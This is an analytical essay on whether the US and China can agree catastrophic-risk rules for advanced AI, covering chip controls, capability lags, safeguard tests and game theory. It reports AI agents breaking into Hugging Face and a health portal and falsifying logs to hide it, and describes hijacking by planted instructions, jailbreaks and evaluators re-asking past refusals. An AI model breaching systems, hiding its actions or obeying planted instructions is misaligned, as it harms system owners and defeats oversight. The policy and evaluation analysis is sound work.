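# Negotiating catastrophic-risk guidelines for advanced AI between rival great powers, and the limits of verification

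## The rivals, the technology and the risks

The United States and China are the two leading developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and compete over it for money and military power. Since 2023 their governments have talked, on and off, about common rules to keep the technology from causing a catastrophe. Catastrophic risk here means the chance of harm on the scale of mass deaths, or of the lasting failure of systems that a society depends on, through an accident, misuse, war or a loss of human control over AI systems. A guideline is any stated common rule of conduct between states, from a spoken understanding between two presidents to a full treaty.

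In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison wrote that only the United States and China had the talent, research institutes and computing capacity to train the most sophisticated AI models. At the time China looked like a distant second. Then in early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which put Chinese AI "squarely at the global frontier", according to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025). Others still see a gap, but its size matters less here than the fact that both countries are competing.

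Russia is not a leading AI developer, but its nuclear arsenal is comparable in size to America's, so a rule about AI in nuclear forces that left Russia out would miss much of the danger. Conditions for agreeing on such a rule are poor. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, notes that the United States left a major missile treaty in 2019 and that Russia in 2023 suspended its part in New START, which limited both countries' long-range nuclear weapons.

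### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Making one starts with chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. The American company Nvidia designs the leading ones. A developer puts tens of thousands of them in a data centre, a building with ample power and cooling, and links them to work as one machine.

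The next step is the training run. A model is a huge set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which start out random. The chips run text through the model, compare its prediction of each next token (a fragment of text) with the real one, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this over trillions of tokens. The processing this takes is called compute and is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations.

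A common rule of thumb puts the cost of a run at six FLOP per parameter per token. Take an invented model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of text:

6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Nvidia's H100 chip, announced in 2022, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second in real use. At that rate, the training run would take one chip about 9,500 years, or 40,000 chips about three months. Anyone who wants to slow a rival's AI programme therefore looks first at its chips.

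The model that this run produces can do little more than continue a text. In later training, the developer shows it examples of good answers and rewards it for finishing tasks, until it follows instructions, writes working software and acts as an agent, carrying out a job over many steps with little supervision. Developers also add safeguards, measures that stop a model from doing or assisting serious harm. For example, they train the model to refuse requests for help with a nerve agent, filter what users type, or let only vetted customers use the riskiest functions.

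A company may keep a model's weights on its own servers and sell access, which lets it watch for abuse, repair faults or withdraw the model. It may instead publish the weights, as DeepSeek did with R1. Anyone can then run or alter the open-weights model, including by training the safeguards out of it, and nobody can recall it. A finished model still needs chips to run, though one copy needs far fewer than training did.

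### Four routes to catastrophe

A developer can lose control of its own system. In 2026, during what was meant to be a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report carried by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Neither event was close to a catastrophe, but the worry is that a more capable system could behave the same way after getting into the controls of a power grid or a hospital network.

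Misuse by people outside any government is an older fear. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo but killed nobody, because it had grown a harmless vaccine strain. The cult had money, premises and the will to kill, but lacked skill. Kissinger and Allison ask whether AI could let individuals or small groups make viruses that kill on a scale once reserved for great powers. A model that corrected a group's laboratory mistakes would supply the skill Aum lacked, and if the model had open weights, no company could cut off the group's access to it.

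States can also cause harm on purpose. In December 2015, hackers whom American prosecutors later identified as Russian military intelligence officers cut power to some 225,000 Ukrainian customers for several hours. Skilled people spent months preparing the attack. AI agents could do much of this work against many targets at once, and keep doing it. A US export rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), lists "targeted cyber-disruption" as one reason to keep advanced chips from China, along with the development of more effective weapons of mass destruction.

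Militaries can escalate to a catastrophe that no one wants. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the alarm false. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had set off the satellites' sensors. Software that turned such a signal into a recommended response within seconds would leave an officer in Petrov's position little time to doubt it. AI might do damage even when it works well. If it could reliably find submarines at sea, it would expose the weapons that a country counts on to survive a first strike, and a government that fears losing those weapons has a motive to fire first.

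In practice the routes overlap. A government that finds foreign AI agents inside its electricity network cannot easily tell a runaway experiment from the start of a war. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, told VOA that an incident touching nuclear command systems should reach both countries' leaders quickly. Otherwise, one government might retaliate for an accident that the other could have explained in a phone call.

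### The competition that any guideline has to live beside

A company that delays a model for another two months of testing may lose customers to a competitor that does not. Kissinger and Allison called this competition a "gladiatorial struggle" and expected companies to give too little weight to national interests. They also observed that private firms were far ahead of governments in developing AI, so two presidents who agree on a rule for frontier models are making promises about what OpenAI or Alibaba will do.

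The Chinese government has shown that it can discipline its companies, but how hard it tries depends on how strong it thinks its position is. Singer and Sheehan find a cycle in Chinese policy since 2017, when the government set out its ambition to become a global leader in AI by 2030. The leadership tightens control when it feels strong and loosens it when it feels behind. In the crackdown of 2020 to 2022, for example, it fined Alibaba $2.8 billion. OpenAI's release of its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 came as a shock. Chinese regulators then drafted a regulation with a standard of truth and accuracy that no developer could have met, but they had softened it by July 2023, after companies and scholars objected. If the cycle holds, China should be more willing to accept limits on AI when it believes it has caught up. Singer and Sheehan are wary of predicting even that much, because confidence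 in the technology now coincides with a weak economy for the first time since the cycle began.

The fight between the two states is mostly about chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and it tightened the rules a year later. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes the rules, said they targeted chips "critical for military advantage". According to Singer and Sheehan, the early effect was modest because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that stayed within the limits.

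In December 2025 President Trump changed course and said approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a good Nvidia chip though no longer its best. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) sets out the conditions imposed in January 2026, which capped shipments to China at half the quantity sold to American customers for use in the United States and required independent testing there. Beijing then limited H200 imports to push its companies towards domestic processors. Around 600,000 of the chips sat in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, and several large internet companies got about 10,000 each. On 17 November 2026 Nvidia said it no longer ships its licensed Hopper chips, which include the H200, to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that the company gave no reason. Nvidia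 had sold $2.4 billion worth of these chips there in the previous quarter.

So each government now restricts the same trade, for opposite reasons. The progress of China's own chip programme is less clear. James (2026) writes in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that domestic chips have cornered the Chinese market, while US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks that Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". Both could be right, because a government that keeps foreign chips out can secure the market for its own manufacturers whatever the quality of their chips.

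Chinese companies could also rent compute, using chips over the internet in data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. The Commerce Department restricted this with its remote-access rule of 16 November 2026, which took effect three days later. (The rule calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, as an executive order now requires US agencies to do.) According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. The same limit applies to companies from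 Russia, Iran and other countries under a US arms embargo.

An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts it at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. At that limit, the hypothetical training run above would take more than twelve years. The rule therefore applies far below the scale of a frontier run and will affect many customers who were never going to attempt one, though it exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies use.

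Lawyers disagree with BIS about whether these restrictions are new. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls them a significant policy shift and quotes earlier BIS advice that selling computing capacity fell outside the export rules. BIS now says that supplying compute to Chinese companies in this way has been illegal since 2023. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) is openly sarcastic about that claim.

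The Chinese reaction matters more for the prospects of a guideline. China's Commerce Ministry said that the American measures depart from the consensus the two presidents had reached, and it threatened countermeasures, according to *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Bessent said on 20 November that the presidents' understanding on human involvement in military decisions had "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Washington, then, sees a safety agreement and a chip blockade as compatible, while Beijing has at least begun to argue that the blockade violates what the leaders agreed.

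### Where the question came from

Kissinger at first doubted that AI arms control was possible. In 2019 he warned that AI weapons might be harder to control than nuclear ones because states would develop them in secret, MIT Technology Review reported in *AI arms control may not be possible, warns Henry Kissinger*. "With AI, the other side's ignorance is one of your best weapons," he said. By the spring of 2023, Lamberth and Scharre were asking in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* how feasible it would be to limit military uses of AI, and what governments could do early to improve the odds.

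Kissinger and Allison published their essay that October, basing their argument on the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union found common interests even while racing to build weapons that could kill hundreds of millions of people. Neither wanted the bomb to spread to other states. Each could suffer if terrorists stole a weapon from the other, so they told each other how they kept their arsenals secure. None of this required trust or friendship. Kissinger and Allison inferred that Washington and Beijing could do something similar. They urged President Biden and President Xi to meet privately and tell each other how they saw the risks and what they were doing at home to prevent catastrophe.

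The authors rejected any scheme that would require the leading states to give up part of their sovereignty. They argued that a halt to AI development, or a global governmental body to control it, would fail as similar nuclear proposals had, because no great power that fears for its survival has ever given up a technology that a rival might use against it. In the longer run, they wanted an international framework, negotiated at first among the countries with advanced AI programmes, and an agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. They acknowledged that agreement would be harder for AI than for nuclear weapons because companies lead its development, it moves too fast for negotiations that last decades, and it is digital, whereas warheads are physical objects that inspectors can count.

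That last concession is the weak point of the essay. In its account of the Cold War, constraints emerged where each side could verify what the other was doing, but it offers no method for verifying anything about AI. The concession may also go too far, because although a model's weights fit on a few disks, the tens of thousands of chips that trained it are harder to hide, since they fill a building and use a lot of electricity.

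The meeting that the essay called for produced little for three years. By 2026 heads of state could picture the risk more easily, because American AI agents had broken into computer systems without authorization, and the next break-in could be in China. After the September summit the two governments agreed to set up a channel to warn each other of dangerous incidents, and AI was on the agenda again when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that the relationship allows.

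Whether he is right depends on three questions. Do governments that intend to keep competing have reason to agree on anything? If so, what could they agree on that would lower the risk of catastrophe? And which of those promises could either government check?

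## Does a state have to lead in AI to be a catastrophic risk?

A government that expects to stay ahead in AI may see no need for an agreement, because it assumes that a rival that trails cannot do it much harm. The argument against this assumption has four premises:

1. Whether an AI system can cause a catastrophe depends on what it can do, whether or not somebody else has a better one.
2. A country that is behind reaches a given capability soon after the leader.
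3. A country in a hurry to catch up may have weaker safeguards, or handle accidents worse.
4. The harm crosses borders.

If all four premises are true, winning the race does not remove the risk. This conclusion does not depend on the third premise, because a follower as careful as the leader would still be a second source of danger. The stronger claim, that the follower is more dangerous than the leader, does require it. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, have made that stronger claim about China at least twice.

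### Two American versions

Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley argue in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2023) that a state can be a catastrophic risk without leading in AI. During the Cold War, the superpowers' arms race drew attention away from civilian reactors. Yet the worst nuclear catastrophe of the period happened at Chernobyl, an obscure power station in Soviet Ukraine, and it did not depend on the Soviet Union winning that race. A flawed reactor and a series of operators' mistakes released, by their figure, 400 times the radiation of the Hiroshima bomb, and what they call "authoritarian crisis bungling" made matters worse. Estimates of premature deaths range from hundreds to tens of thousands.

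In *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, published by Joe Webster, the two say they think China is now the most likely place for an AI disaster of this kind. Kelley described a loose safety culture, a drive to try things Americans would hesitate to do, and a long record of mismanaged crises that the state then makes people forget. She said about 80 percent of Chinese people are more hopeful than worried about AI, compared with about 35 percent of Americans. Drexel cited COVID and He Jiankui, who edited the genes of human embryos. Kelley said that people who raised the alarm about COVID, SARS and HIV-contaminated blood had faced harassment or detention, so she doubted that China would learn from its failures as the United States had.

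None of these cases involves AI. They are evidence about how the Chinese state treats bad news, and they would matter a lot if an AI accident unfolded like an epidemic, with a few days in which a warning could still help. They tell us much less about how carefully an engineer at Alibaba tests a model. (A Chinese court sent He to prison, so the authorities do not always look away.)

Daniel Remler, also at CNAS, relies less on history in *Red Lines* (2026). He looks at the models of seven Chinese developers and asks officials to judge the danger "in absolute terms", by what the systems can already do. He argues that a policy based on rankings makes officials complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks. A Chinese system that could run a cyber campaign by itself would threaten the United States even if an American system could run a better one.

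Remler mostly leaves loss of control to other researchers. He worries about the Chinese state using AI against its rivals, and about Chinese companies publishing models that terrorists or hostile governments can use. Drexel and Kelley mainly fear accidents, while Remler mainly fears deliberate harm, so evidence that supports one concern doesn't necessarily support the other.

### What the second-best system can do

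The best test of the first premise so far is probably a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran it in July 2026 and published the results as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

The testers had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, well behind the strongest American models, which averaged 28.5, but it completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own, once someone had told it to and given it a way in. A real network might be harder to attack, because the simulated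 one had no defenders and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms.

Remler argues that a better American model does not by itself protect a company with a network like that, and the test supports this claim.

Absolute measurements also show which dangers are not yet present. In another part of the assessment, testers gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser and asked them to write working attacks. The most serious attacks let an attacker run any code on the target. The strongest American models achieved this for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it for none.

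There is less evidence about biology. Remler reports that DeepSeek's R1 scored 38.6 percent on the text-only questions of a virology test on which the human average was 22.6 percent. A good score on questions about laboratory work doesn't show that a model could help someone make a weapon, and Remler calls the biological risk uncertain. But if a model did help someone make a dangerous virus, the virus would be just as deadly even if a US developer had a better model.

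The premise is weaker for cyberattacks in general, because the harm depends on the defence as well as the attack. If defenders use a better model to find and repair a flaw first, an attacker who finds it later gains nothing. The premise is weakest for military uses such as hunting submarines, where the outcome depends mostly on relative capability. The argument is therefore strongest for engineered diseases and accidents.

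### How far behind the follower is

Most of the measurements compare open-weights models with closed ones, whose developers do not publish the weights. The best open models of 2026 have been Chinese and the best closed models American, so the gap between open and closed models is a fair proxy for the gap between China and the United States.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months. On 70 short cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best American models of February. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it only matched Opus 4.5, which the American company Anthropic had released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. UK AISI is less confident in the longer lag because it tested models on fewer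 networks than tasks. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months.

To compare models beyond cybersecurity, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used an index that combines scores from many tests. Its *Open-weight models*, by Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson, reported in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI had earlier put the average at three months, so its figures do not show open models catching up.

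CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in five subject areas and put it about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own results had suggested about two months. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included some that are not public, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model to do well on them. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, also suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

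The true lag may also be longer than these comparisons suggest. They run from one public release to another, and an American company may have a stronger unreleased model. UK AISI also warns that its figure does not predict whether open models will match the unusually large jump in cyber capability that it saw in two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026. The lag could instead be shorter if a Chinese company is holding back a closed model better than anything it has published. Epoch AI's data show no sign of this among models on sale, since Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored slightly below Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6.

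Four to eight months is therefore a reasonable reading of the evidence, and a year would not be absurd. How much capability does that represent? Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes an estimate that UK AISI made in February 2026. UK AISI measures a cybersecurity task by the time a human expert needs for it. The length of task that the leading models complete 80 percent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If the follower travels the same path some months later, then:

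leader's task length ÷ follower's task length = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

If the length of task that AI can reliably complete doubles every 4.7 months, a leader four months ahead can complete tasks 2^(4/4.7), or about 1.8, times as long as the follower can. With a seven-month lead, the ratio is 2^(7/4.7), or about 2.8. When the leader can reliably complete a ten-hour task, a follower four months behind can complete one of about five and a half hours, and a follower seven months behind can complete one of just over three and a half.

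The result depends heavily on the pace of progress. UK AISI's previous estimate, from November 2025, was a doubling every eight months, and at that rate the same two lags would give ratios of only 1.4 and 1.8. So when progress speeds up, a follower can stay the same number of months behind and still fall further behind in what it can do. This helps explain why US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described DeepSeek as "trailing far behind" while others said China was a few months away. The lag in months matters more for the argument here. If a model becomes dangerous once it can complete a ten-hour attack, the follower's model becomes dangerous four to seven months after the leader's, whatever the leader can do by then.

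### Whether the follower is less careful

Remler repeats the claim that agents built on DeepSeek's models are 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. The claim comes from tests that CAISI published in September 2025, which compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. The 19 sets of tests covered subjects ranging from mathematics to security.

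The figure of 12 refers to hijacking, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material that an agent will read while working, such as an email or a web page. A hijacked agent follows that instruction instead of doing its user's task. In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and passed on login details. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, followed the planted instructions on average 12 times as often as the American frontier models in the test.

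The "12 times" figure describes one model from May 2025 and does not carry over to newer ones from other companies, so by late 2026 it is out of date as a claim about Chinese AI. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a similar test with four malicious tasks hidden in emails, calendar entries or documents. For each combination, the testers used the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks, and none succeeded against GLM-5.2. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, the model resisted longer than other open models but not as long as closed American ones. American models are also vulnerable to such attacks, which in another test cited by Remler succeeded 27 percent of the time against OpenAI's o1-preview and 77 percent of the time against DeepSeek's R1.

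Hijacking also has little to do with catastrophic risk, because it usually harms the person using the agent. It matters more whether a model will help a user who wants to do something terrible, and here the evidence against Chinese developers is stronger. In the 2025 tests, CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards. With it, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

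GLM-5.2 did better, but unevenly. CAISI sent it 30 cyber requests with an openly malicious purpose, and it refused most of them, even with a jailbreak. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks, without stating a malicious purpose, it never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint assessment.

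CAISI's tests may be biased, because it belongs to the US Commerce Department, which is trying to sell American AI abroad. Commerce Secretary Lutnick announced CAISI's 2025 results with the words "American AI dominates". But UK AISI, which doesn't have the job of selling American AI, also reported that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro occasionally refused requests, and the testers got past this by asking again.

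The safeguards can be erratic. Remler reports that the refusal rate of Tencent's Hunyuan models on a set of questions about harmful biology fell from 98 percent to 6 percent between one release and a later one, and that of ByteDance's Doubao models fell from 96 percent to 7 percent. The rates recovered after public tests exposed the drop. Remler concludes that the developers add safety measures to match published scores. That may well be true, but it also means that Chinese companies respond to bad published scores, which is useful for anyone hoping to influence them to know.

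China's regulations look strict on paper. By Remler's account, developers must register public-facing AI products with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and pass a security assessment before launch. Rules from 2022 and 2023 give the authorities access to training data and model parameters and require models to reflect "socialist core values". Remler considers the system a tool of political control rather than of safety in the Western sense. That is surely true of much of what it checks, but a regulator that can hold back a model because of what it says about Tiananmen Square could also hold one back for helping with a pathogen, if it chose to test for that.

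Some Chinese officials and experts seem to be thinking along those lines. Singer writes in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that technical experts convened by TC260, a key Chinese standards body, have discussed terrorists' use of open-weights models and the possibility of AI helping novices make biological weapons. Singer also gives a version of the "hurry" premise that does not depend on old epidemics. The Chinese government wants AI throughout the economy within a decade, and he thinks it could spread the technology faster than the state can deal with the consequences, although he mostly means unemployment and social unrest.

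Very little Chinese safety testing is public. Remler found no technical paper on a Chinese model that mentioned tests for biological risks, even though Chinese regulations nominally require safeguards against them. Z.ai published no results of its own for GLM-5.2 on cyber capability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology does test models for safety, but it publishes short results without naming the models. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based group, runs standardised cyber tests, and Remler used the results in his own charts. Developers may do more testing than they publish, but tests that a foreign government has never seen can't reassure it much.

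So the third premise holds up for misuse, at least for the models the two institutes have tested, but for accidents it still rests on analogies with reactors and epidemics.

Default safeguards matter less for an open model because users can remove them. Remler acknowledges that American open models share this weakness. A follower's choice of what to release may therefore matter more than how careful it is. For example, a Chinese company that tests carefully and then publishes a very capable model could create more risk than a careless one that keeps its model on its own servers.

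### Which harms cross borders

The effects of a disaster can cross borders. On 28 April 1986, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radiation from Chernobyl before Moscow had announced the accident. An engineered virus would spread further, and a cyberattack could reach other countries almost instantly. AI models spread too, and CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek's models on model-sharing platforms had risen by nearly 1,000 percent between January and September 2025. Such models can also be cheap to run. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt to attack its simulated network would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro, against $85 for the older Anthropic models used for comparison.

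Some accidents would mainly harm the country where they happened. If an AI system wrecked the electricity supply of a Chinese province, most of the victims would be Chinese, and foreigners would suffer mainly through trade, unless Beijing mistook the failure for an American attack. The fourth premise is therefore true of diseases, cyberattacks and wars, but only partly true of accidents.

### What a lead can still do

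The events of 2026 are an obvious problem for this argument, because new dangers appear first where the capability does. OpenAI's models were behind the Hugging Face break-in and, according to Australia, another at its health portal. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the models whose jump in cyber capability prompted international warnings, were both American. In the same month, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned of AI capable of crippling governments and businesses, saying "The timeline is not years, it is months," according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026).

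Remler complains that Western researchers and regulators have concentrated on American developers and given Chinese ones "a free pass". That complaint is harder to defend after the summer of 2026. An American laboratory is a good guess for where the next unprecedented accident will happen.

But this objection concerns which country has such incidents first, and it was never part of the argument that the follower would. If the second premise is right, Chinese laboratories will have the capability that made those incidents possible within a year, and open models quite possibly will too. China could learn from the American accidents by then, though Drexel and Kelley would doubt it, and there is no evidence yet either way.

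A better objection is that a lead gives defenders time. According to The Straits Times, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026 that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said were already being used in cyberattacks. UK AISI similarly describes the lag as a period in which defenders can use the best closed models to prepare before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards.

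This is true, and it is a good reason to want a lead, but a lead helps only if defenders use the time. A software company can repair a flaw in days and send the repair to every customer. A hospital that runs old equipment may not be able to replace it within a budget year, let alone four months. The outlook is worse for diseases, because a country needs vaccines, masks and laboratory capacity as well as knowledge. A lead also does nothing to prevent an accident inside a Chinese laboratory. Bessent himself said that Chinese models are already being used for attacks, so the lead does not keep the danger away.

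The most obvious way for the United States to lengthen the lag is through the export controls on chips described earlier. Remler reports that Chinese developers have admitted that chip shortages have hurt them, and quotes Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu (now Z.ai), who said in early 2026 that the gap might be widening. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that without exports of advanced chips, the United States would have more than ten times China's computing capacity. Controls also limit how many copies of a finished model a country can run at once, which matters if the fear is that a state will direct thousands of agents against a rival's networks.

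The measured lags are less encouraging. UK AISI's measure fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026, while controls were in force. As Remler himself points out, one reason is that Chinese developers can train their models on the answers of better American ones, a practice he calls adversarial distillation. This gives them part of the capability without the computing power that produced it, so American progress also advances theirs.

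Suppose that controls doubled a seven-month lag to fourteen months. With the length of tasks that models can complete doubling every 4.7 months, the leader's models could then complete tasks almost eight times as long as the follower's models could. Despite that lead, China would still get models with any given dangerous capability, seven months later than it otherwise would have. That delay could help defenders a great deal.

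### The same argument from Beijing, and two policies

None of the four premises is specific to China, so an official in Beijing could make the same argument as Remler or Drexel and Kelley about the United States. The argument would be simpler, because the United States already has the most capable systems and there is no lag to estimate. US companies are racing to stay ahead of each other, and their agents have already broken into other people's computers. Remler also mentions reports that the US military used Anthropic's Claude to help choose targets in Iran in 2026, in a campaign that hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours. A Chinese general could reasonably find that worrying.

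The official would have to change the third premise, since American closed models do better on most of the safeguards tests above. He could argue that better safeguards did not prevent the incidents of 2026, and that a company can switch them off for its own government. Remler would answer that American companies are subject to courts and a free press, while Chinese companies are subject to a party that tolerates no independent power. That answer may persuade an American, but it is unlikely to reassure a government that regards the American military as its main threat.

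Each side can thus conclude that the other is dangerous regardless of which is ahead in AI. But people who accept all four premises have drawn opposite conclusions about how to respond.

One policy is denial, which means keeping the rival below the dangerous level for as long as possible by withholding chips, guarding model weights and preventing distillation. Remler takes this position, writing that the most effective policies reduce China's overall capacity to develop and use AI. He calls people who advocate cooperation with Beijing on shared risks "willfully ignorant" of how the Communist Party uses AI safety. His actual recommendations are milder, and consist largely of testing Chinese models quickly, warning the public and sharing information with allies. The argument supports denial only if the delay is long enough to outweigh the harms, including those from the rival's response. A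 China with fewer chips might spend less of its computing power on safety tests, or refuse to discuss accidents with the government that is trying to hold it back. It is unclear how large this effect would be, but an advocate of denial has to assume that it is smaller than the benefit of the delay.

The other policy is negotiation. If a trailing rival can still cause a catastrophe, the leading state has reason to care about that rival's safeguards, accident reports and decisions to publish models, and developing AI faster at home will not improve any of these. The unstated assumption is that an agreement would change the rival's behaviour. For that, the rival must see enough danger to itself to want a rule, and the leading state must be able to tell whether the rival is keeping it, or be able to live with finding out too late that it was not.

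Drexel and Kelley took a position between the two. They supported limits on chips and wanted democratic countries to write norms for AI, arguing that even if China ignored a norm, others could use it to judge China's conduct. Drexel did not expect China to abide by such norms "unless there's some way we have really solid verification". He thought such verification might come too late to be useful, so he wanted ways to monitor dangerous work in Chinese laboratories in the meantime.

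## When restraint is rational for competing states

A government that worries about its rival's AI has a reason to want rules for it, but those rules would bind its own programme too. Whether it should accept them depends on what it expects the rival to do and how bad it thinks a disaster would be. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show how much each factor matters.

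### Why rivals race when neither wants to

No world government can enforce an agreement between states, so each has to protect itself. The political scientist Robert Jervis explained in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe. This security dilemma can arise without hostile intent. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could cut Germany off from its colonies. American chip controls raise a similar problem, because what Washington regards as protection can look to Beijing like a plan to keep China weak.

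Jervis compares two games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Two rational players who play once therefore both defect and end up worse off than if both had cooperated.

The stag hunt comes from a story by Rousseau. Hunters can trap a stag if everyone stays at his post, but anyone can leave to chase a rabbit, and then the others get nothing. Each hunter likes a share of the stag best, so he stays if he trusts the others to stay and goes after a rabbit if he doesn't. The game is also called the assurance game or the trust dilemma. Nobody wants to exploit the others, but each fears being the only one who stays.

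A government can easily get such a comparison wrong by leaving out an option. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memo about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. It left out the case in which neither did. The argument that the United States must build a dangerous AI system because otherwise China will also leaves out the possibility that neither builds it.

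States may also care about relative gains, meaning how much they gain compared with a rival. A deal that makes both countries richer then looks bad to the one that gains less.

### One rivalry, three games

In a simple model, two states each choose whether to race or restrain themselves. If only one races, it gains 10 and the other loses 10. If both race, or neither does, neither gains on the other. Racing also raises the chance of a disaster that hits both, from 1 percent if neither races to 6 percent if one does and 9 percent if both do. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. If the disaster does harm L to each state, a state's payoff is what it gains or loses to its rival, minus the chance of disaster times L.

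| What happens | Payoff to the state | L = 100 | L = 250 | L = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | −0.01L | −1 | −2.5 | −4 |
| It races alone | 10 − 0.06L | 4 | −5 | −14 |
| It restrains alone | −10 − 0.06L | −16 | −25 | −34 |
| Both race | −0.09L | −9 | −22.5 | −36 |

At L = 100, the two states face a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by racing whatever the other does. If its rival shows restraint, a state gets 4 by racing and −1 by showing restraint too. If its rival races, it gets −9 by racing and −16 by showing restraint. So both race and get −9, although both would prefer the −1 they would get if both showed restraint.

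At L = 250, the rivalry becomes a stag hunt, in which each state does best by matching its rival's choice. If the rival restrains, restraining yields −2.5 and racing yields −5. If the rival races, racing yields −22.5 and restraining yields −25. At L = 400, restraining is better whatever the rival does.

If its rival shows restraint, a state that races gains 10 but raises the risk by five percentage points, so restraint is better when 0.05L exceeds 10, which means L above 200. If its rival races, a state that shows restraint loses 10 but lowers the risk by three percentage points, so restraint is better when L exceeds about 333.

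Between those values, whether a state should restrain itself depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to do the same. At L = 210, that likelihood must be at least 88 percent. The threshold falls to 50 percent at L = 250 and 17 percent at L = 300.

Concern for relative gains makes restraint harder. A disaster that hits both states equally leaves the gap between them unchanged, so a state that cared only about the gap would race however large L was. If each state instead subtracts half of its rival's payoff from its own, the two turning points triple, to 600 and 1,000.

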